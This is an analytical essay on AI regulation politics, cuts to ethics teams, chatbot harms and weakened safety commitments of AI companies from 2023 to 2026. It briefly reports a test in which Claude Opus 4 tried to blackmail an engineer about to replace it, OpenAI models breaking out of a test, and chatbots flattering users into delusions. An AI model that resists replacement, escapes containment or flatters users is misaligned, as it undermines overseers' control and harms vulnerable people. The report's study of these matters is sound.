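The administration's allies had less success in stopping states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to ban most such regulation for ten years, but in July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court instead.

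### Altman's second testimony

Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, two years after he had asked for an agency to license the most powerful models. He called mandatory government approval "disastrous" and told Cruz's committee that he wanted a single, light set of federal rules, because companies would struggle to comply with fifty sets of state rules. Two months earlier, OpenAI had asked the White House to protect companies from state laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government.

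Altman had asked for national rules in his first testimony, so OpenAI could say that opposing SB 1047, a Californian bill, was consistent with it. That doesn't explain why he later rejected national approval too. His case was mostly about speed and competition with China. If he had come to think the models less dangerous than he once feared, even though they had become much more capable since 2023, that would have been the obvious reason to give. The testimony is therefore weak evidence that he had changed his mind about the risk, though he had clearly changed his mind about regulation, or at least about what to say to a Republican committee.

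### Political money and accusations

In August 2025 investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included a16z and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It aimed to help candidates who favoured light national rules and defeat those who didn't. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored a bill similar to California's. Meta set up its own committees to influence state elections.

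Two former members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, started a rival effort called Public First, aiming to raise $50 million. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's advocacy group, which meant that the companies Andreessen had suspected of wanting a cartel were funding opposite sides in the same elections.

Relations between the companies and the safety groups were getting worse. Encode, a small nonprofit, had backed both Californian bills. On 10 October 2025 its top lawyer, Nathan Calvin, wrote that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home during dinner to deliver a subpoena from OpenAI. The subpoena demanded his private messages about SB 53, among other things. OpenAI also subpoenaed at least six other nonprofits.

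Kwon replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI, and that it was reasonable to ask who was funding Encode and whether it was coordinating with Musk. Calvin said that Musk had no part in funding Encode, and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate critics. Asking about funding seems fair in a lawsuit, but Calvin's messages about a state safety bill had little to do with whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. Achiam, by then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the subpoenas didn't seem great and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

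Three days after Calvin's post, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), an essay about his fear of AI. The essay compares AI systems to creatures in a dark room that people would like to believe are only a pile of clothes on a chair. Clark, a former technology journalist, said he had come to this view reluctantly.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser, responded by accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging startups. Dario Amodei answered that Anthropic agreed with the administration on many things, sold its models to a great many startups, and had supported the revenue threshold that exempted small companies from SB 53's main requirements.

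Sacks was right that Anthropic lobbied for state rules, and a reputation for caution probably helps it win customers. But he exaggerated Anthropic's role. Wiener introduced SB 1047, the bill that alarmed the industry most, and Anthropic declined to support it until he weakened it.

### Why the mood changed

Money best explains the companies' resistance to regulation. By mid-2025 OpenAI reported more than $10 billion in annual recurring revenue, and Anthropic was reportedly earning over $333 million a month, according to Kraus. They had far more to lose from a delayed release than in early 2023, and they needed still more money from investors.

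France's government turned against AI regulation well before Trump's return. It had once proposed extending the European Union's AI law to general-purpose models, but eighteen months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing the idea. In between, the French startup Mistral had raised €105 million, and one of its co-founders, a former government minister, was warning that compliance costs could kill it. Newsom, a Democrat, also vetoed SB 1047 before the American election.

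The change of government explains more about how companies talked. Air Street Press describes technology firms rushing to present themselves as champions of American values as Trump's victory became more likely. Mark Zuckerberg gave money to Trump's inaugural fund, and Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic opened their models to military use. An executive who was still privately worried about AI safety would have had good reason to do the same.

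Competition with China became a much stronger argument in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful model called R1 and Nvidia's shares fell by a record amount. Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". He had already argued in 2023 that the United States had to compete with China, and even Hinton, who feared AI, had said so that year.

The absence of a disaster, by contrast, could give an honest person a reason to be less afraid. Air Street Press noted in late 2024 that the danger from AI-designed biological weapons remained mostly hypothetical, that deepfakes hadn't wrecked any major election, and that AI agents were too unreliable for the most sophisticated attacks. Freethink added that Chinese companies had released powerful models with very limited safety training, and nobody had used them to hack the Pentagon.

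How much the lack of an obvious AI disaster by the end of 2025 should reassure someone depends on what they had expected. Someone in 2023 might have thought it equally likely that dangerous AI was close, with a 20% chance of such a disaster by the end of 2025, or far off, with a 1% chance. When none happened, they should have lowered the probability that it was close from 50% to about 45%. Someone who had expected a disaster almost as soon as models passed GPT-4 should have changed their mind much more. But most signers of the extinction statement were worried about systems far more capable than any that existed in 2023, and two or three years without a disaster are weak evidence about those.

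Air Street Press also cited Amodei as evidence of the changing mood, since he had warned the Senate about biological attacks in 2023 and then published a 15,000-word essay on AI's benefits in 2024. In that essay, Amodei wrote that he still considered the risks serious and was describing the benefits because people underestimated them too. His company, Anthropic, supported SB 53 a year later. The unreliability of AI agents was also no longer reassuring by July 2026, when OpenAI's models were capable enough to break out of a test and into Hugging Face.

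## Work on present-day harms since late 2022

Most of the evidence suggests that the AI industry's work on bias shrank after 2023, so concern about bias does not seem to have replaced its fear of extinction. Several large companies broke up their AI ethics teams, company researchers paid less attention to bias, and in 2025 the US government began to attack fairness work as left-wing politics. Some other present-day harms got more attention, mainly harm to children, delusions that chatbots encourage, and sexual deepfakes.

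### Cuts to ethics teams

The big technology companies built up their ethics teams in the late 2010s and began cutting them in September 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

| Company and team | Date of cut | Size | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Responsible Innovation | September 2022 | About two dozen people | Most of them moved to product teams |
| Twitter, machine-learning ethics | November 2022 | All but one member | Twitter had to reduce its workforce |
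| Microsoft, ethics and society | October 2022 and March 2023 | About 30 people in 2020, 7 after the first cut, none after the second | The work now happened inside product teams |
| Meta, Responsible AI | November 2023 | The whole team | Members would keep supporting responsible AI across the company |

Bove (2023) reported in *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* that Amazon's streaming service Twitch also laid off its ethical AI unit in March 2023. The Financial Times had listed Google among the companies making cuts, but Google told Bove that this was inaccurate and that it was still investing in its teams.

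Information Age's *AI ethics staff layoffs across big tech bring safety concerns* put the number of people affected by these cuts in the dozens, a small share of the tens of thousands whom technology companies were laying off at the time. Some of the teams may simply have been easy to cut when money was short. Meta's share price and profits, for example, were falling when it broke up its Responsible Innovation team, according to Fortune (2022).

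On the first evening of the mass layoffs that followed Elon Musk's takeover, Twitter cut the team that audited its algorithms. The company had stopped using a photo-cropping algorithm after the team found evidence of racial bias, according to Gizmodo (2022). Rumman Chowdhury, who led the team, later complained in an interview quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2023) that people mistook such work for a "woke liberal agenda".

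Musk had been warning about extinction since 2014, and his cuts at Twitter covered about half of the staff. His signing of the call for a pause less than five months later therefore does not show that he had shifted his concern from bias to extinction.

The reasons are clearest at Microsoft, because somebody leaked a recording of John Montgomery, a vice president, speaking to the ethics and society team after the first cut. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* quotes him. He said that Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, wanted OpenAI's newest models in customers' hands "at a very high speed", and that most of the team would move elsewhere because of this pressure. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he declined but promised that the team wasn't going away. Microsoft eliminated it five months later.

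Microsoft said it had hundreds of people working on AI ethics, including those in a separate office that wrote its rules. Moving ethics staff into product teams can help because they can catch problems during design, but they then answer to managers whose job is to ship the product.

The Bing Image Creator is an example of what a separate ethics team could contribute. Before its launch, Microsoft's ethics team warned that a prompt containing an artist's name could produce images "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works", and proposed blocking the names of living artists. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without blocking the names, though the company said it had made other changes in response to the warning.

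The race to release products is a much simpler explanation for these cuts than fear of extinction, which explains them poorly. Twitter and Microsoft made their cuts before the open letters of 2023, and Meta made its second cut under leaders who had not signed the extinction statement. Scott did sign it, but seven months after Montgomery named him as a source of the pressure to move fast.

### What company researchers published

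Companies can continue a team's work after disbanding it, so their published research is useful evidence. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares research published by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025.

They searched a large open database for papers with terms such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer" in the title or abstract, and added research from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI. This gave them 9,439 papers on generative AI. They kept those that used at least one word from a list that included "safety", "bias", "fairness" and "alignment", then had an OpenAI model check whether each paper was about making AI safer or more reliable. That left 1,178 papers, 383 from companies and 795 from universities.

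The model then used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of eight categories, such as alignment, testing and evaluation, or ethics and bias. For most of the analysis, Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper equally among its authors. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company got credit for half a paper.

Strauss and colleagues found that companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing and paid less attention to bias. By the end of the period, they wrote, only academics were still paying attention to ethics and bias. Companies still published safety research, which made up 16% of their papers on generative AI, compared with 12% of universities' papers. But they published little on how products affect people after release. On misinformation, for example, the researchers counted 8 company papers and 53 academic ones.

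This is a move away from work on bias, but not clearly toward work on catastrophe, because the alignment category included anything that made a model more "functional, helpful, and harmless". A chatbot that follows instructions better is also easier to sell, so a company could publish many alignment papers without anyone there worrying about extinction. Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and ideas about existential risk, but their data can't separate their effects.

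Strauss and colleagues' method could also miss work on bias. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper was about alignment but also tested the model for bias, and a system that allows one category per paper would probably have counted it only as alignment. The full version of the paper seems to be missing from the data. They also left out system cards, which companies publish with new models and which often include bias tests. Because they searched for generative AI, they would have missed a new study of face recognition like *Gender Shades*.

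Published papers are also only part of what researchers do. Google DeepMind has reportedly held back research for competitive reasons, and a company that finds discrimination in its own product has a legal reason to keep quiet. But general secrecy can't easily explain why papers on alignment increased while those on bias declined. The figures and the broken-up teams make it likely that companies gave bias a lower priority.

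### The distraction argument

Many AI ethics researchers thought talk of extinction was making this neglect worse. On 31 March 2023, Gebru, Bender and two colleagues replied to the call for a pause, which had cited their "Stochastic Parrots" paper. Their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023) agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks on AI-generated material. But it said the letter steered the debate toward imaginary "powerful digital minds" and away from harms that were already happening. Its examples included companies taking artists' work without permission and workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems.

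Their complaint depends on an argument that they didn't set out formally:

1. The public, journalists and lawmakers have limited attention.
2. Talk of extinction takes attention that would otherwise go to present-day harms.
3. So companies and governments do less about those harms.

They also objected that describing AI as a powerful mind shifts responsibility from the companies to their machines. This objection would matter even if people had unlimited attention.

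The argument spread well beyond AI ethics. A Nature editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* criticises, told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". Britain's House of Lords said exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

Total attention to AI grew enormously after ChatGPT came out, so every kind of concern about it could get more attention. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) argue in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that ChatGPT probably also caused the surge in investment that critics often blame on talk of extinction.

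The second step requires that increased talk of extinction come at the expense of present-day harms rather than other subjects. Swoboda and colleagues point out that in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, the bill aimed at catastrophes. They also cite President Biden's executive order, which covered both kinds of danger. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that there can be trade-offs. For example, an engineer who spends a month removing prejudice from training data may do nothing to make a future AI easier to control.

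Risto Uuk, the second author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the call for a pause, so he has a stake in the answer. The evidence from legislation is also limited, because a list of laws that passed can't show how many more lawmakers would have written if nobody had mentioned extinction. The critics' best example is probably the Bletchley summit, which focused on the most capable models, though its declaration also mentioned bias and privacy.

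### Testing it on the public

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present-day harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

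Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter, though not every experiment included all three questions.

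The extinction headlines had some effect. Compared with the control group, readers rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument were right about the public, their ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. These were the changes:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
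|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
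| Impact if they happen | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low p-value means that a change this large would be unlikely if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. The adjustment accounts for the many tests Hoes and Gilardi ran.

Six of the seven changes go against the distraction argument, but only one of those six is statistically convincing. The seventh, a fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, fits the argument but just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It would be a fairly large effect if real, but it didn't reappear in the third experiment, which had more participants. People in the third experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

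The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary people stop worrying about bias or lost jobs. But they can't show what happens after years of such headlines, and participants could rate every danger highly without having to choose among them.

Companies and lawmakers do have to choose. A company may have the money for ten alignment researchers or ten fairness researchers, but not both. Decision-makers may also hear far more from one side than the other. Testing the argument on them would require budgets, hiring records or lawmakers' calendars. When the University of Zurich announced the result, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" happening at the expense of present problems.

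### The campaign against "woke AI"

Washington put much more direct pressure on fairness work, which companies had advertised a few years earlier. In March 2025 Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and ten other technology companies. According to The New York Sun's *After a Campaign Against DEI, Trump Administration and Allies Turn Their Attention*, the Republicans were investigating past efforts to "advance equity" in AI and to reduce "harmful and biased outputs".

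That month the government's standards agency also sent new instructions to outside scientists working with the US AI Safety Institute. Biometric Update reported that the agency had removed "AI fairness" and "responsible AI" from the scientists' objectives, along with "AI safety". The agency now asked them to reduce "ideological bias".

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral, and that don't favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). A company that loses its contract for breaking these terms may have to pay for the removal of its model. The order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it counts as DEI in AI.

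At least one real failure supported the order's case. In February 2024, Google's image generator drew Vikings and America's founders as people of the wrong race, apparently because Google had overcorrected for the tendency of such tools to draw mostly white people. Sundar Pichai called the results "unacceptable", and Google took the feature offline.

The order's text allows a lot of fairness work. It covers only what the government buys, and a company can meet the neutrality rule partly by disclosing the instructions it gives its model. It also condemns "discrimination on the basis of race or sex", so a bank could still audit its lending model for racial bias. But big companies usually sell much the same model to everyone, so the order could also affect what other customers get. And a cautious lawyer might advise against a project with "equity" in its name while Congress was demanding documents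 about such projects.

Some people outside the companies expected a large effect. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer, a civil rights advocate, predicted "massive influence in the industry" in an article that FIPA, a Canadian privacy group, reposted. Neil Sahota, who advises the United Nations on AI, told Michigan Public (2025) that the demands were "freaking tech companies out". According to The Star's *Tech industry tried reducing AI's pervasive bias* (2025), the sociologist Ellis Monk, whom Google had asked to help make its AI products more inclusive, was also concerned.

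These are predictions, and it is hard to measure how much fairness work companies have since dropped. The campaign can't have started the decline, because companies broke up their ethics teams in 2022 and 2023, and Strauss and colleagues stopped counting papers two months after Trump took office. But the campaign gave companies that had already lost interest in bias a good reason not to return to it.

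### Children, delusions and sexual deepfakes

By then public concern had moved to the relationships people were forming with chatbots. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, a company whose users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. Other families also sued, accusing the company of making its chatbots addictive and of encouraging teenagers to harm themselves. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI over his suicide.

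Researchers had mostly overlooked chatbot addiction and people forming relationships with chatbots. Strauss and colleagues found no papers on either topic in their collection. Not all companies became more careful after the first lawsuits. The same study notes that Meta later allowed its chatbots to take part in explicit romantic role-play.

Chatbots can encourage delusions partly because companies train them on human feedback. People often prefer well-written agreement to a correct answer that contradicts them, so the model learns to flatter. If someone tells it they have discovered a secret code in the news, it may help them find more of it. This is an alignment failure as well as a present-day harm, because the developer wanted a helpful model and got one that flatters users. Companies have published few papers on the problem, and several of those came from Anthropic, one of the companies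 most worried about catastrophe.

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. With more than 800 million weekly users, that is roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people, so even a rare failure can hurt a lot of people. The estimates don't measure how often ChatGPT made things worse, because many of these users would have been ill anyway.

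Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) says they mainly accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. The states say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI also faced more than a dozen private lawsuits. It replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

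OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Californian parents sued. As with the facial recognition companies in 2020, it is hard to know how much the company would have done without outside pressure. The lawsuits are better evidence of the concerns of parents and state officials than of the industry's concerns.

These harms had a political advantage over both bias and extinction. Some were already visible at home, for example to parents whose teenagers talked to a chatbot every night. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction haven't produced lasting public campaigns, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to picture themselves in the scenario. They found that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raised more concern.

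Protecting children also appealed to both American parties. In April 2025 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 2 for the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Trump signed it in May. That December he ordered officials to challenge state AI laws, complaining that Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" might force models to give false answers. In the same order, he called for a national law that would override state rules but leave state child safety laws in place.

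The European Union made a similar choice for different reasons. On 2 December 2026 it began to ban AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photo of someone into a fake nude, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Lawmakers had added the ban to the EU's AI law through an amendment meant mainly to reduce the burden on companies. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the same amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan, until December 2027 at the earliest. Those rules require developers to check their training data for bias.

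## What AI companies promised on safety and what they did, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, the leading AI companies weakened several of their most important safety promises, usually because keeping them might have put the companies behind a competitor. But in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also restricted powerful models and delayed training for safety reasons.

### How a safety framework works

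Most of the promises are in the companies' safety frameworks. A company names a dangerous ability, known as a capability threshold, and tests its new models for it. The framework lists the safeguards that a model with that ability needs. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company is supposed to pause until they are.

One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a biological weapon. If tests suggest that a model might have this ability, Anthropic has to add filters that block dangerous requests and answers. It also has to protect the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the filters. Anthropic first applied these safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the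 threshold.

Testing is probably the weakest part of the process. Anthropic (2026) explained that its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't show that a model would be much help in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

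Companies also mostly do their own safety evaluations. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step. The company thought this had made little difference, but a test that doesn't bring out a model's full abilities can miss dangerous ones.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI, promised to publish safety frameworks. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set.

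### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if Anthropic's models outgrow the company's ability to make them safe.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed that promise. It kept the safeguards it already had. But it turned many of the stronger ones it had planned, such as protecting weights from foreign governments, into recommendations for the whole industry, and said it couldn't commit to following them alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still promises a delay in some situations, which apply only to extremely capable models:

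| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly has a significant lead | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| All its close competitors have strong safety measures | Delay as needed until it matches them |
| A less careful competitor is close behind or ahead | No promise to delay |

The last situation is the most likely. Dario Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reprints in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

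Anthropic's main reason was that if one company stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic had also hoped that its thresholds would prompt governments to act, but US policy had shifted toward competitiveness and growth. One company also couldn't provide some of the safeguards by itself. For example, the research institute RAND had concluded that nobody could yet protect a model's weights from the world's most capable cyber powers, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

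Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who followed Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an online discussion of the change, one critic recalled that almost every Anthropic employee they had asked called the policy an explicit commitment and told them to hold the company to it.

The old promise was weaker than it sounded, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor didn't match them (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). In 2023 the footnote applied only in an "extreme emergency", but in October 2024 Anthropic broadened it to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They criticized the new policy at first but came to prefer it, partly because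 the old one gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. The new policy requires a public report on the risks of Anthropic's models every three to six months, but Anthropic writes the report itself, and outsiders have to review it only in narrow circumstances.

The timing of the rewrite strengthens the critics' case. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said it was becoming difficult to rule out that its newest model could do all the work of a junior AI researcher. If a model crossed that threshold, the old policy required Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. The new policy dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one, for a model that doubles the speed of AI progress.

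Because Anthropic didn't argue that AI had turned out to be less dangerous than it had feared, the rewrite is good evidence that competition had changed what the company was willing to promise, but not that its leaders were less worried. Still, a promise to stop is most useful when stopping is hard, and Anthropic gave up its promise as that time was approaching.

### OpenAI's clause about competitors

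OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. The 2025 version addresses "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself, with two thresholds for each. A model that reaches High could make an existing danger significantly worse, and needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical could create an unprecedented danger, and needs safeguards even during development.

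In the same revision, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another company released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed and that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully add to them. It would also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

OpenAI's reasoning was much like Anthropic's. If a dangerous model is already on the market, a company that refuses to release a similar one may lose customers without making anyone much safer. But if every company has such a clause, one careless release could lower the standard for all of them. For example, if one company releases a model that can help people make viruses, a second could relax its rules and release another, and a third could then cite both. OpenAI's conditions would slow this process, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met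 them.

Another criticism of the revision, made in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, was that it required safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" risk without really explaining what would be sufficient. OpenAI also stopped tracking whether its models could manipulate people, because it thought this didn't fit its criteria for severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this reasoning unconvincing. The first version had considered a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests.

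In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

### Computing power and staff

Researchers need computing power to study large models, so the amount they get is a good measure of how seriously a company takes their work. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. The company promised the project 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, to be used over four years.

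The promised amount was fixed at a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 computing power, so if the company's total grew tenfold, it would be only 2% of the new total. The team doesn't seem to have received even that. In Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, Kahn (2024) cited about six people familiar with the matter, who said that the company repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never came close to providing a fifth. OpenAI hasn't published figures that would confirm or refute their account.

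Leike resigned in May 2024, days after Sutskever. He wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, but he had led the team, and his account matches what the other sources told Fortune. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year into the four-year project. Several others followed:

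| OpenAI team | Its job | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling AI smarter than people | Dissolved in May 2024, with the work passing to other research teams |
| AGI Readiness | Advising on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for human-level AI | Disbanded in October 2024 |
| Mission Alignment | Explaining OpenAI's mission to staff and the public | Disbanded in February 2026 |
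| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks from new models | Reportedly disbanded in July 2026, which OpenAI disputes |

Miles Brundage, who had reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* favourably in 2015, led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team. When he left, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier company was ready for human-level AI. In the most recent and least clear case, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its preparedness team, but OpenAI replied that the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

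Members of a disbanded safety team, like those of the ethics teams, can continue their work elsewhere in the company, but many of OpenAI's left. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of staff working on the safety of human-level AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Some of those who left joined Anthropic, so they remained in the industry.

In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (2024), Shah and colleagues reported that their teams had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024. Companies don't publish comparable figures for the rest of their staff, so it's unclear whether the share working on safety rose or fell.

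### Quicker tests and late reports

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023. By 2025 it was giving some testers only a few days, according to Criddle's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, in the Financial Times. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. That probably explains some of the change, because automated tests can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, but they help less with dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

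Companies also released models before explaining how they had tested them. In the White House commitments of 2023, they had promised to publish a report on every significant new model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report about three weeks later, arguing that the first version was only experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report, because it didn't consider the model to be at the frontier. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its safety report more than a month later. It had also missed its own May deadline for finishing its safety framework.

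Other reports became much longer. Anthropic's report on its Claude 3 models in March 2024 had about 40 pages. Its report on Claude Opus 4 had 120 a year later, and the one on Claude Mythos Preview had more than 240 in April 2026. Length is a crude measure, but some of the added material was embarrassing for Anthropic, which could have left it out if it only wanted to look safe. For example, the report on Opus 4 described a test in which the model tried to blackmail a fictional engineer who was about to replace it.

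Strauss and colleagues found that the companies were also publishing more research on alignment and testing. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for dangerous behaviour and published the results, which is unusual for direct competitors. So outsiders learned more about some dangerous models than they had in 2023, though often after the models had been released to the public.

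### The Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause, has tried to combine evidence like this into school grades. Its staff collect public documents and send each company a questionnaire, and independent experts then grade the companies. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) used 37 indicators in six areas to grade nine companies in July 2026. These were the overall grades and the grades in three of the areas:

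| Company | Overall | Existential safety | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Overall grade in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ | B− | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | D+ | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | C | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | F | C− | D− | D |
| Z.ai | D− | F | D− | C− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | D− | C− | D− |
| xAI | F | F | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D− | D |
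| Mistral | F | F | F | F | Not graded |

No company got better than a D+ in "existential safety", which mostly covers how well a company has prepared to control AI smarter than people. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that Meta, xAI and DeepSeek had also done very badly in this area in December. The low grades fit what some of the companies say about themselves. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

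Four of the eight companies graded both times did worse in July, and only Meta did better. Small changes don't mean much, though. OpenAI lost its C+ because it scored 2.28 and needed 2.3. The leading companies have improved since the first edition in December 2024, when Anthropic got a C and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a D+. This comparison is rough because the institute has changed its indicators since then.

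The Index also rewards companies for publishing information, so a secretive company could be more careful than its grade suggests. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) says the scores don't certify how safely any particular model behaves. The institute isn't neutral, since it campaigns for much stricter control of AI, although outsiders do the grading. The ranking of the companies is probably more reliable than the grades, which depend on how much safety the graders think is enough.

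### Anthropic restricts Mythos

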